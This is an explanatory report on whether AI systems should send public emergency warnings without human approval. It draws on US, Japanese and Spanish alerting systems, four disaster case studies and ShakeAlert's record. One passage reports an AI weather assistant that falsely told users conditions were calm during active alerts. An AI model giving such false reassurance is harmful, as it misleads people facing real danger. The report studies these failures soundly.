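# Should AI systems be permitted to issue public emergency warnings without human sign-off?

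## What a public warning is and what it would mean for an AI to issue one

A public warning is an official message that tells people in a stated area that they are in danger and what to do about it. Examples include flood, tornado and wildfire warnings, and orders to stay indoors after a chemical leak. An alerting authority sends the warning through official channels. This is usually a government agency, such as a county emergency office or the US National Weather Service (NWS). Each warning normally goes out only after sign-off, or approval, which is a decision by a named person at the agency to release that particular warning.

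Software already reads river gauges, scans camera images for smoke and forecasts storms, and it can draft the warning message. An AI system that issued a warning would detect the threat, write the message and send it to the public without anyone approving it first.

Much of what is called AI early warning does not involve an AI issuing warnings without human approval. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for faster adoption of AI-powered early warning systems. ANI reported in *UN Chief* (2026) that he based his case on coverage, saying that 128 countries now have multi-hazard systems but a third of countries remain unprotected. A government could follow that advice and still have an official approve every warning.

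### From the first sign to the all-clear

Suppose heavy rain falls at night in the hills above a town. The first step is detection, in which upstream gauges send their readings by radio to a computer and a model estimates how high the creek will rise. If the estimate passes a set level, the computer pages the official on duty.

The official then has to decide whether to warn. Mileti and Peek (2000) divide this decision into several judgments, including whether the risk justifies a warning, how to send it, and which protective action to ask for (shelter, evacuation, a move to higher ground). Even for a simple threat to a small area, they expect considerable discussion among the people involved. The issuance delay is the time between the first sign of a threat and the release of the warning. The lead time is the time between a person receiving the warning and the floodwater reaching them, and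 every minute of issuance delay shortens it.

Next, staff write the message. A complete message gives its source, the hazard, the location, the time and guidance on what to do. Staff usually write several versions during the emergency. PreventionWeb describes them preparing a 90-character phone alert, a 360-character one, a broadcast version, and messages for commercial messaging platforms and social media. They also choose the area to warn, typically by drawing a boundary on a map. If the boundary is too wide, they alarm people the flood will never reach, and if it is too tight, they fail to warn some people in its path.

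The next step is to release the warning. *Alerting Authorities*, a guidance page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines the "alert originator" as the individual person at the keyboard who composes and issues the alert.

Delivery takes seconds, but the public takes longer to respond because many people look for confirmation before they act, which researchers call milling. If the creek falls or the gauge turns out to be faulty, the authority should send the town a correction saying that the danger has passed or never existed.

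A warning system can fail in two basic ways. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that does not occur or does not threaten the people warned. A missed event is a danger that people were not warned about in time. Human sign-off affects both, because an official who pauses to check a doubtful reading may prevent a false alarm but may also delay the warning about a real flood until it is too late.

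### The channels

In the United States, alerting authorities send public warnings through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that FEMA operates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) traces it to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which President George W. Bush ordered the government to combine several warning systems into one. An authority writes its message in FEMA-approved software and submits it once. IPAWS authenticates the sender, then confirms that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international data format that lets phone networks, broadcasters and websites all use the same alert. A false warning with valid credentials and correct formatting would pass both checks, so any judgment about whether the danger is real has to be made before the message is submitted.

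The gateway sends the message out through several channels. One of them, Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), carries it to mobile phones. Under the rules set out in the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, the text can be up to 360 characters long, with a 90-character version for older networks. The regulator now proposes to retire the shorter version. Carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, although older equipment and phones with location services switched off are exempt. Most carriers use cell broadcast, in which towers transmit the alert to every compatible phone in range. Nobody needs to sign up, and according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*, the alerts arrive even when the network is too crowded for calls.

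Radio and television stations broadcast warnings through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). They collect alerts from IPAWS over the internet and also monitor one another's broadcasts. When a station picks up coded tones for its own area, it retransmits them, and the next station picks them up. IPAWS also sends alerts to weather radio and can reach road signs and sirens.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025), a Cold War predecessor of today's alert system needed about 20 minutes in the 1950s to pass on a defense message and get every station off the air. Alerts now go out in seconds, so any large time saving on the sender's side has to come before release, in detecting the emergency, deciding whether to warn and writing the message.

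Other countries have close equivalents. Japan has J-Alert, and the UK has Emergency Alerts, which phone masts broadcast to every compatible device in range (UK government, *How emergency alerts work*). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) required member states with public warning systems to extend them to mobile phones by June 2022. According to EENA (2022), the European emergency-number association, either location-based text messages or cell broadcast meets this requirement. ETSI's *European Public Warning System (EU-ALERT) using the Cell Broadcast Service* (2019) sets the standard for cell broadcast.

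### Three kinds of machine

People who argue about "AI warnings" often have different machines in mind, and the machines go wrong in different ways.

The simplest automated warning system follows a fixed rule on a sensor reading, such as sounding a siren when water passes a set mark. Few engineers would call that AI, but it can act without approval. Earthquake alerts work on much the same principle, and they already reach people in seconds with no one approving them. A fixed rule fails when the sensor breaks or when the reading is only loosely related to the danger. Only a few of the undersea earthquakes capable of causing a tsunami cause one, so a rule that warned the coast based on magnitude alone would produce mostly false alarms. The advantage of a fixed rule is that anyone can read it, work out when it will trigger a warning and change the threshold.

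A learned detector or forecast model is harder to interpret. Engineers train it on past examples, such as images of smoke or records of floods, and it scores new data using the patterns it has learned. Such systems can work well. At 5:19 one morning in September 2023, a camera system run by the University of California San Diego and its partners alerted firefighters to a possible fire near Grass Valley, California. Ya Libnan's *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026), relaying the university's account, reports that the first emergency call came 42 minutes later, when crews were already on the scene. They held the fire to under a quarter of an acre. This is a secondhand account of one success, with no count of false alarms, and the alert went to professionals who could check it in person.

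Learned detectors also make mistakes that no one would think to rule out. In October 2025, a gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reconstructs the episode. Reading the detector's code would not have revealed this error. Engineers can run such a model on thousands of past cases and count its errors, but they can't be sure that the next case will resemble those.

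Forecast models belong to the same category, though the time pressure is different. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report that their company's models predict urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. These are the company's figures for its own products, but if they are accurate, they weaken the case for skipping approval, because an official with a week's notice has time to review a draft warning.

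The third machine is the language model, an AI system that generates text and could therefore write the warning itself. FEMA already offers authorities a dashboard that drafts 90- and 360-character alerts from a few details about an emergency, using descriptions and advice that experts vetted beforehand for more than 50 hazards. A language model instead writes new sentences, any of which may contain a hallucination, a fluent statement that neither its input nor the facts support. For example, a warning could correctly report a flood but give wrong information about the evacuation route.

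A language model's output also depends heavily on what the surrounding software feeds it and how its instructions are worded. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested this on an assistant that answers people's questions about the weather but does not write official warnings. The test replayed 117 recorded cases, 69 of them with a real NWS alert in force. When the software withheld the alerts, 26 of the 69 answers described calm conditions or no immediate threat. Telling the model to admit that it could not see live alerts did not help, as 31 of the 69 answers were still falsely reassuring. Supplying the alerts eliminated the false reassurance. But under a neutral prompt, the model then reported some level of danger in 28 of 32 cases where no alert existed, compared with none under the assistant's regular prompt. A follow-up experiment traced part of that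 difference to one sentence in the regular prompt, which tells the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency.

One person, who also built the assistant, labeled the answers for false reassurance, so those percentages deserve some caution. The swing from 28 to zero does not depend on that labeling, because it comes from a severity field in the output. Unlike a river gauge's reading, that severity rating changed when an instruction was reworded. Fadurudeen also found that the software around the model had been treating NWS test broadcasts as real alerts. All ten "tsunami" cases in an early version of the data were tests.

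Some emergency offices already use language models. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is already widespread. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama chose to publish a chatbot's graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might hit, but the meteorology was wrong.

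A working system would probably combine these machines. A learned model would detect a possible emergency and score it, a fixed rule would determine whether the score was high enough to issue a warning, and a template or language model would supply the words. Permission can also be partial. Letting a detector release a warning that officials wrote in advance is a much smaller step than letting a language model release one that nobody has read.

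### Where a person can stand

When an official must approve each warning, the default is that nothing goes out, including when the official is asleep, unsure, or in a meeting.

If humans can stop a warning but don't have to approve it, the message goes out unless someone intervenes, perhaps during a short countdown. The Baltimore County case shows how much the power to stop a warning depends on the people who respond to it. School staff looked at the footage, recognized the chip bag and canceled the alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway. Four students who have sued say that at least six patrol cars arrived and that some officers had their guns drawn. A state inspector general later found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool. That alarm went to police rather than to the public. A phone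 broadcast would be even harder to take back, because a correction could only follow the original message.

Officials can also set the rules in advance, choosing the hazards, thresholds, areas and wording, and let the machine act within those limits. They then make their judgments earlier and in calmer conditions, and somebody remains answerable for the rule even though nobody chose the particular warning. This works best when officials can foresee what they are authorizing, which they largely can with a fixed rule and a prewritten message but cannot with free text from a language model.

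### The positions

Some people hold that a person should approve every warning. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Public Safety* (2026), an article by the technology vendor PANEOTECH, argues that public alerting needs an institution that is accountable for it, and that an algorithm cannot take on that role. This argument does not rest on error rates, so making the model more accurate does not address it. The position is hardest to defend for earthquakes, where waiting for approval can mean that people get no warning.

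In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, published in Domestic Preparedness, emergency managers Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello focus on coordination. They imagine a forecasting system that sends flood alerts and evacuation routes straight to phones while officials are still convening. Residents set off along roads that no one has verified, and officials scramble to align their own message with the alerts. Kates and Martuscello want emergency managers to work alongside the system and validate its predictions. But their scenario also shows an advantage of automatic warnings, as they partly concede, because residents start leaving the flood zone before the meeting ends.

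A narrower view allows automatic release only when waiting for approval would use up most of the lead time. This clearly includes earthquakes and excludes a cyclone forecast two weeks ahead. The disputes are about cases in between, such as a tornado, a flash flood or a fast-moving fire at three in the morning, when approval might take five minutes or fifty depending on who answers the phone.

Others would accept automatic release with a veto for a wider range of hazards. Unlike a system that requires approval, this lets a warning go out when the official cannot be reached. It also lets a warning go out unchecked when nobody is at the desk, so its safety depends on someone watching. The countdown must be long enough for that person to read the message but short enough for the warning to still be useful.

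The most permissive position is that an AI system should issue warnings wherever its record is better than that of officials, counting false alarms, missed events and delay together. If the system warns more people in time and alarms fewer unnecessarily, requiring human sign-off leads to more deaths. But comparing the system with officials requires records for both, and the worst dangers are rare. The alerts that Fadurudeen collected included none in the NWS's "extreme" category. The logging computer was in sleep mode for 77 percent of the collection period, so the alerts most likely to be missing were short-lived tornado and flash flood warnings, for which saving a few minutes would matter most.

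## Who approves a warning and how long approval takes

Approving and sending a warning usually involves several people. One notices the danger, another has the authority to order a warning, and a third holds the login for the alerting software. They lose time phoning one another, looking for information and choosing which streets to include. Much of this delay would remain even if an AI system could send the final message without approval.

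### Who sees, decides and sends

American weather warnings have the shortest approval chain. In each of the NWS's 122 forecast offices, meteorologists watch the radar around the clock, decide whether to warn and issue the warning through IPAWS themselves. FEMA does not review or approve the text, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). A person still signs off on every warning, but that person works at the desk where the storm first appears on radar, so the warning doesn't wait for anyone else's approval.

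The offices also make some decisions in advance. The NWS grades flash flood warnings by expected damage, and those at the lowest level do not go to phones. The Austin/San Antonio office, whose area floods often, decided to issue all its flash flood warnings at the two higher levels so that they would all go to phones.

Evacuation orders come from local government, where the approval chain is longer. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) describes the process in Los Angeles County in January 2025. Fire and sheriff's commanders at a command post chose the zones to evacuate. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management at the post phoned the list to colleagues in the county's emergency operations center. Those colleagues had the credentials to send alerts, but they were miles from the fire and had no part in the decision. They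 prepared the alert in software called Genasys and sent it.

Los Angeles County signed its expanded Genasys contract only in the November before the fires, and OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that four staff members had trained on the system when the fires began. The county's emergency office had 37 full-time employees for about ten million residents. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found the county's policies "unclear and contradictory" about who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders.

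A US jurisdiction can get permission to send alerts with little training. According to *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Jeannette Sutton's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, the jurisdiction must buy alerting software from a private company. One person must complete a two-hour online course, and one person must show that they can send a message in FEMA's training system. The jurisdiction does not need a written procedure, message templates or a training plan. Other staff may have access to the alerting system without having taken the course.

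After that, an authority has to send a practice message every month. FEMA supplies the wording, does not evaluate any map boundary the sender draws, and cuts off live access after three missed months in a row. The exercise confirms that the sender can work the software but does not test whether they can tell a real emergency from a doubtful one, which is the main thing people expect of a human approver. More than 1,600 authorities now use the gateway. FEMA describes the choice to issue a warning as "a matter of local judgment."

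Under US law, the weather service, a county and a sheriff's office can all send phone alerts about the same flood, and private organizations with a public safety mission may also be eligible. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president, the FEMA administrator or the president's designees can order an alert to the whole nation. They have never done so outside a test.

Article 23 of Japan's Meteorological Service Act bars anyone except the Japan Meteorological Agency from issuing warnings of dangerous weather, earthquakes, tsunamis, storm surges or floods, apart from exceptions set by cabinet order. One exception lets a mayor issue a tsunami warning when the town cannot receive the agency's warnings in time. A company that issued a public flood warning based on its AI's prediction would break the law even if the prediction was correct.

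In Japan, the agency forecaster who sees a flood threat also issues the warning, and the law requires the agency to pass it to prefectures, police and the public broadcaster NHK. The mayor decides separately whether people should leave their homes. City staff gather the agency's warnings and local river levels, then send out the mayor's evacuation instruction by loudspeaker and phone. The agency's monopoly therefore covers only warnings that a danger exists, and hundreds of local officials decide what residents should do.

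In Spain, the state weather agency, AEMET, issues color-coded weather warnings, and river basin authorities measure the flow in rivers and ravines. Each region runs its own civil protection service and sends its own ES-Alert messages, which make phones sound. In a serious emergency, a regional minister usually directs the response, and technicians at the region's emergency center write the alert and send it on that minister's authority. The experts who know most about a flood therefore work for a different government from the person who approves the warning. The national interior minister can take over by declaring an emergency of national interest.

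The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, wants each country's national weather service to be the only official source of weather warnings, so that people don't get contradictory messages. A government could follow this principle and still automate warnings, because the principle doesn't specify whether a person or a machine inside the weather service should release them.

### Where the minutes go

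Delay in issuing a warning can come from detecting the threat, deciding to warn, writing the message or releasing it. Approval delay, strictly defined, is the time a finished, justified warning waits for a named person to agree to it. Dropping sign-off removes only that delay. An AI system might also detect threats earlier and write messages faster, but it could do both with an official still approving the result.

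During the Texas flood, a forecaster could be looking at a water level more than 20 minutes old, because the river gauge at Hunt, in Kerr County, sent a reading every 15 minutes and each reading took another six or seven minutes to arrive. In Los Angeles, the delays came after detection. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports a finding that each notification took 20 to 30 minutes to go out. The McChrystal consultants counted 209 evacuation notifications for the Eaton and Palisades fires together.

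Dam engineers have studied issuance delay more closely than most, because they need it to estimate how many people a dam failure would kill. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* includes assumptions about warning and evacuation among the inputs to these estimates. Needham, Sorensen and colleagues explain that the US Army Corps of Engineers brought in social scientists because the results are sensitive to those assumptions. Two of those scientists, Sorensen and Mileti, studied the 2017 evacuation below California's Oroville Dam in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (2018). They distinguished the time officials take to issue a warning from the time the warning takes to spread and the time people take to act on it.

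In its simulations of dam failures, the Corps draws the issuance delay from a range of possible values instead of assuming one typical figure. An average can hide rare, long delays. Suppose a county official approves warnings in five minutes on 95 nights out of 100, but takes 90 minutes on the other five because nobody answers the phone. The average delay is just over nine minutes, but if the flood arrives in an hour, one warning in 20 comes too late to help anyone.

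Planning can speed up the decision to issue a warning while still leaving it to a person. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* provides a checklist for issuing the first warning and a table that matches protective actions to the area under threat and the time left. Officials who have filled in such a table beforehand don't have to debate evacuation from scratch during the emergency.

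Dam research measures the total delay, so it can't show how much of it is approval. Measuring approval time requires tracking the timing of individual warnings.

### West Altadena, January 2025

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7 in the mountains above Altadena, an unincorporated community north of Pasadena. Half an hour later, high winds grounded all aircraft, and commanders could no longer see the fire from above. The county sent advisories to 12 zones at 6:48 p.m. and the first evacuation orders at 7:26. All the Altadena zones that received them lay east of Lake Avenue, a north-south street. Residents west of it received no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m. According to LAist, 18 of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue.

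Reports of fire west of Lake Avenue began at 10:50 p.m. Los Angeles County's *Eaton Fire Synopsis of Findings and Timeline* quotes reviewers who could not match those early calls to any building in the damage records, and who date the first confirmed structure fire there to 12:55 a.m. Evacuation orders went out about two and a half hours after that. Commanders took the first 83 minutes to recognize that the orders were needed. At 2:18 a.m. a fire chief at the command post overheard radio reports that the flames were moving west, and immediately saw that more zones had to be evacuated. Choosing the zones and relaying them took until about 3:00, and staff at the operations center needed another 25 minutes to prepare and send the orders.

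No finished message appears to have been waiting for approval during any of these intervals. The chief who saw the need for evacuations belonged to the command that ordered them. Automation could have saved at most 67 minutes after 2:18, most of which went to selecting zones, passing them along and preparing messages. Software could do those tasks faster and still leave final approval to a commander.

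Citygate Associates concluded that there was "no failure" to request the orders sooner, because commanders did not know where the fire was. The county hired the firm at the request of the fire department whose decisions Citygate was examining, so that conclusion deserves some caution. In Citygate's own timeline, a battalion chief reported a structure fire west of Lake Avenue at 11:49 p.m., three and a half hours before the order.

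The reviewers also disagreed about a possible earlier warning. Fire staff in the field recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that the county evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but commanders did not remember this. Citygate then found text messages, sent just after a phone call between the two sides, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, at the eastern end of the fire. The county had already ordered both to evacuate about 20 minutes before. McChrystal Group accepted in its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the earlier review, that the texts do not confirm the recollection. The texts can't rule it out either, since nobody has produced a recording of the six-minute call. If the suggestion was made, someone with authority heard a correct warning and did not act on it for more than three hours. That would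 be a failure of decision or communication, and the strongest argument in this case for issuing warnings without human approval.

AI was more likely to help with detection. A National Guard program called FireGuard was mapping the fire from satellite heat images every 15 to 45 minutes, and its maps show flames moving down into a canyon above Altadena at 1:34 a.m. The commanders did not have those maps that night. A model monitoring them could have alerted the command post about 45 minutes before the radio traffic did. It could have done this without permission to warn the public, as long as it had access to the data.

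Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists reviews by the governor's office and the state auditor, and an investigation by the state attorney general, as still under way. Their findings may change this account.

### Kerr County, July 2025

The flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. Federal forecasters and county officials could both send phone alerts that night, but their records of doing so are very different.

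At 12:56 a.m. on July 4, a meteorologist wrote to colleagues and partners that storms merging over the county could cause flash flooding, according to Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). The flash flood warning went to phones 18 minutes later, at 1:14. The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3:00, so people there had 106 minutes of warning, compared with the 65 minutes the NWS aims to give.

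An earlier warning might not have helped at Camp Mystic, a summer camp near Hunt where 28 people died. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded in their *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) that everyone could have walked to higher ground between the 1:14 a.m. warning and 3:00 a.m. But the camp's directors did not think the cabins were at risk, the written plan was for campers to stay inside, and counselors were not allowed phones in the cabins. Elsewhere in Hunt, a resort manager told KSAT (*One month after Hill Country flooding*, 2025) that the first alert reached his phone at 5:30 a.m., more than four hours after the 1:14 warning, when the water had already begun to recede.

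The forecasters did lose some time looking for confirmation. The South Fork of the Guadalupe had no gauges above Hunt, so between 3:38 and 3:43 a.m. they phoned the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office to ask about conditions there. The coordinator did not answer, and the calls to the sheriff's office cut off. At 4:03 they relied on radar and rain gauges and declared a flash flood emergency, their most urgent alert. The 25 minutes between the first call and the declaration came from missing information, since the forecasters did not need anyone's permission to declare the emergency.

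Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream, fared worse. The forecasters issued a river flood warning for the town at 3:33 a.m., but the NWS does not send that type of warning to phones, broadcasters or weather radio. The first phone alert covering Kerrville went out at 5:34, and the river reached flood stage there at about 6:00. If the 3:33 warning had gone to phones, people would have had 147 minutes before flood stage instead of 26. A person had already approved that warning, but a rule about which types of warning go to which channels kept it off phones. The agency could change that rule without involving AI.

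NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, objected to judging the service by a single town. It said the 65-minute goal was an average, and that the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The inspector general replied that an average hides how little notice some communities get. That seems right to me for any warning system, automatic or not, because longer notice in other towns didn't help people in Kerrville.

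The county's own approval chain broke down. The state committees found that when the flooding began, the county judge (the county's top elected official) was away and unaware of it, and the emergency coordinator was sick and asleep with no one standing in. Click2Houston's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025) reports that the sheriff slept until 4:20 a.m. The judge told lawmakers that he woke sometime between 5:00 and 6:00, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

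At 4:22 a.m. a volunteer firefighter radioed the county's dispatchers to request an alert through CodeRED, the county's notification system. A dispatcher answered, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor," in a recording that accompanies NewsNation's *'Replace the people that failed us.'* Good Morning America reported that the alert took about 90 minutes to go out. Since 2021 the county could use CodeRED to reach every phone in an area through IPAWS, but someone had to start the process by hand.

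This is the clearest approval delay of the four cases. A person on the scene had identified the danger and asked for a warning, but the request waited for a supervisor's approval. It was already late for Hunt, where the river crested at 5:10, but an alert at 4:22 that included Kerrville would have given people there about 98 minutes of warning.

Dropping the supervisor's approval could have saved up to an hour and a half, but the county did not need AI to do that. It could have let the dispatcher send the alert or named a deputy for the sick coordinator. Automatic release would have made a larger difference in the three hours before the firefighter called, when no county official was awake to request or approve an alert.

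### Valencia, October 2024

On October 29, 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. AEMET, Spain's weather agency, had issued a red warning, its highest level, before 8:00 that morning. Regional and national officials convened an emergency committee at 5:00 p.m. The region's first ES-Alert reached phones at 8:11 p.m., more than an hour after water began running through the streets of Paiporta and other towns.

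Some of the delay came from missing information. Much of the deadliest water came down the Poyo ravine, which is usually dry. The river basin authority reported a low and falling flow there at 4:13 p.m. It did not send another message about the ravine until 6:43, when it reported 1,686 cubic meters per second. Regional leaders blame those two and a half hours of silence. National officials reply that the gauge readings were available online the whole time. Both can be true, and a fixed rule that paged someone when the flow passed a set level would have made up for the missing messages.

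It is harder to blame the data for the further 88 minutes that passed between 6:43 and the alert. According to testimony in the criminal investigation that followed, officials discussed a phone alert, revised its wording and debated whether they had the legal power to tell people to stay indoors. The regional minister in charge said afterwards that she had learned of the phone-alert system only that evening, then withdrew the statement. The region's president was absent for most of the meeting, and it is disputed whether anyone held the message back for him.

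Approval therefore accounts for at most 88 minutes, which also include hesitation and unfamiliarity with the system. This delay is the best European evidence for automatic release, because the people who could approve the warning were awake, together and had the key measurement. But somebody would have had to settle the legal and practical questions beforehand, because a machine could not have sent a stay-indoors order that the officials were unsure they could give.

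### Lahaina, August 2023

The fire that destroyed Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, killed 102 people on August 8, 2023. Firefighters believed they had put out a brush fire that morning and left the site in the early afternoon. Callers reported flames in the same area shortly before 3:00 p.m. Police and firefighters began telling people to leave, but the county did not send its evacuation alert to phones until about 4:15, roughly 80 minutes after those calls.

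Wind had brought down power lines and knocked out much of the area's phone service. Emergency staff on the other side of the island struggled to learn how far the fire had spread, and many residents never received the alert. The head of the county's emergency agency was at a training event on Oahu. There is no good evidence that a completed phone alert was waiting for his approval, so sign-off probably accounted for little of the 80 minutes, though the exact share can't be determined from the record.

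Maui also had outdoor sirens, but nobody sounded them. The agency's head defended that choice, saying residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have fled uphill into the fire. He resigned the next day. The sirens went unused because of a decision not to sound them, not because approval was slow. An automatic system would have overridden that decision only if officials had agreed in advance that sirens should sound for wildfires and had taught the public what that meant.

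### How much of the lead time approval uses

Waiting for a supervisor's approval clearly delayed the warning in one of the four cases, Kerr County, and may have delayed it in another, Valencia. In west Altadena and Lahaina, most of the delay came from finding out where the fire was and telling the people who could act.

How much a delay in approval matters also depends on how soon the danger arrives. The table below compares a five-minute approval with a 90-minute wait like the one in Kerr County. For lead times taken from actual events, the percentages show how much of that time a further wait would have used. The other lead times are typical round figures.

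A five-minute approval delay would make an earthquake warning useless and use up much of the lead time for a tornado. Most floods leave enough time for it, provided that someone answers. A 90-minute wait would use up the lead time for nearly every fast hazard, so the main argument for automatic release in flash floods and wildfires is that some nights the approver can't be reached. Earlier detection weakens that argument. In Kerrville, a five-minute approval would have used 19 percent of the available time with 26 minutes of notice, but only 3 percent with 147 minutes.

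| Hazard | Lead time | Used by a 5-minute approval | Used by a 90-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds to about a minute | All | All |
| Tornado | About 10 minutes | Half | All |
| Tsunami from a nearby earthquake | 10 to 30 minutes | 17 to 50% | All |
| Flash flood, Kerrville, 2025 | 26 minutes | 19% | All |
| Wildfire, west Altadena, 2025 (order to arrival of the main fire front) | 28 to 108 minutes | 5 to 18% | 83% to all |
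| Flash flood, NWS goal | 65 minutes | 8% | All |
| Flash flood, Hunt, 2025 | 106 minutes | 5% | 85% |
| Tsunami from across an ocean | 5 hours or more | Under 2% | 30% or less |
| River flood forecast a day ahead | 24 hours | Under 1% | 6% |
| Cyclone forecast three days ahead | 72 hours | Under 1% | 2% |

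## Warnings that machines already issue without approval

Even a five-minute approval would use up all the lead time of an earthquake warning. Public agencies in the western United States and Japan therefore let software issue these warnings, and Google sends its own to Android phones in most of the world. No official approves any of these alerts before they go out. The systems have run for years, so their records are the best available evidence of how often automatic warnings are wrong, and why.

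### How software warns of an earthquake

Earthquake early warning begins only after a fault has started to break, because nobody can predict an earthquake. The break sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves arrive first and usually do little damage. S-waves bring the destructive shaking and travel at roughly 3.5 kilometers per second, far slower than a phone signal. Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on Google's system, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that this leaves a few seconds for a warning, and sometimes a minute or two.

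The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, an earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. About 1,400 seismic stations stream data to four processing centers. Once at least four stations have picked up P-waves, a program estimates where the earthquake began and its magnitude. Where stations are dense, the first message goes out four to six seconds after the fault starts to break. Two more programs revise the estimate as the rupture grows, one using the strength of the shaking and the other using ground movement measured by satellite positioning stations.

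Magnitude describes the size of the earthquake, but people need to know how hard the ground will shake where they are. Another program estimates this from magnitude and distance, using the Modified Mercalli scale, on which 3 is weak, 4 is light and 6 can cause damage. Under a fixed rule, if the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, a Wireless Emergency Alert goes to the area where the software expects shaking of level 4 or more. MyShake, a free app that California promotes, uses lower limits of magnitude 4.5 and level 3. The USGS and state emergency agencies set the minimum limits in advance, but nobody approves each alert.

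This sequence leaves no time for a person to approve the warning. After the four to six seconds of detection, many users wait another half a second to five seconds for delivery, and then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. Even the shortest of these times add up to almost ten seconds, during which the S-waves travel more than 30 kilometers. A ten-second approval would extend the zone where the warning comes too late by another 35 kilometers. In a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in 2022, the places with the most severe shaking had between zero and 12 seconds of warning, so a ten-second review would have left them with at most two seconds. The reviewer would also have had little information beyond the few seconds of data that the software had already processed.

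ShakeAlert's software rechecks its magnitude estimate before alerting people far from the epicenter. Early estimates tend to be too high, so for the first five seconds the system limits alerts to within 100 kilometers of the epicenter. S-waves take nearly half a minute to travel that far, so the delay still leaves time to warn people farther away. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later it was 5.5. The delay prevented needless phone alerts in Sacramento. Human sign-off also takes time to improve accuracy, but it delays the warning for everyone, including the people closest to the danger.

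### ShakeAlert's record

Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert detected 95 events that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or above (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*). All but one were real earthquakes. The USGS classed seven as false because its catalog had no earthquake close enough in place and time, but six of those were real earthquakes that the software had mislocated, mostly at the edges of the sensor network.

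Sources differ on the number of missed earthquakes. Lux and colleagues list three that the software located very badly and four that it did not detect. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) counts 12 misses in the same period, five of them because the magnitude estimate was too low. It also counts 41 public alerts, all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage.

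Those four years therefore included little of what the system was built for. The system performed worse in the large earthquakes before and after that period. In July 2019, when only Los Angeles County had public alerts, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest in the California desert. McGuire and colleagues report that a usable warning was possible in only 25 to 30 percent of the places with level 6 shaking, and in none with stronger shaking. The software had given too much weight to the first few seconds of data, so its magnitude estimate lagged behind the growing rupture. The USGS then spent years rewriting the software.

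In December 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, where there are few seismic stations. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that the system's first estimate took 15 seconds and put the magnitude at 5.6, which implies less than a hundredth of the energy the earthquake released.

Even a correct warning can arrive too late to help. The Congressional Research Service found that earthquake warnings sent as Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, while those sent through apps usually arrived within five seconds.

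The most common error is warning too many people. In June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, set off alerts to more than a million people (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026). The first magnitude estimate was too high, so the alert area reached Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. For people in Reno that was a false alarm, although the USGS would not count it as one because the earthquake was real. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than have the system leave too little margin and miss an earthquake that mattered (Palma, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026).

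The USGS deliberately set the magnitude 4.5 limit below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for earthquakes that the software underestimates. McGuire and colleagues now think the limit could rise to about 5.5 without making warnings of large earthquakes worse, which suggests that many current alerts do little to protect anyone.

### The false alarm of December 4, 2025

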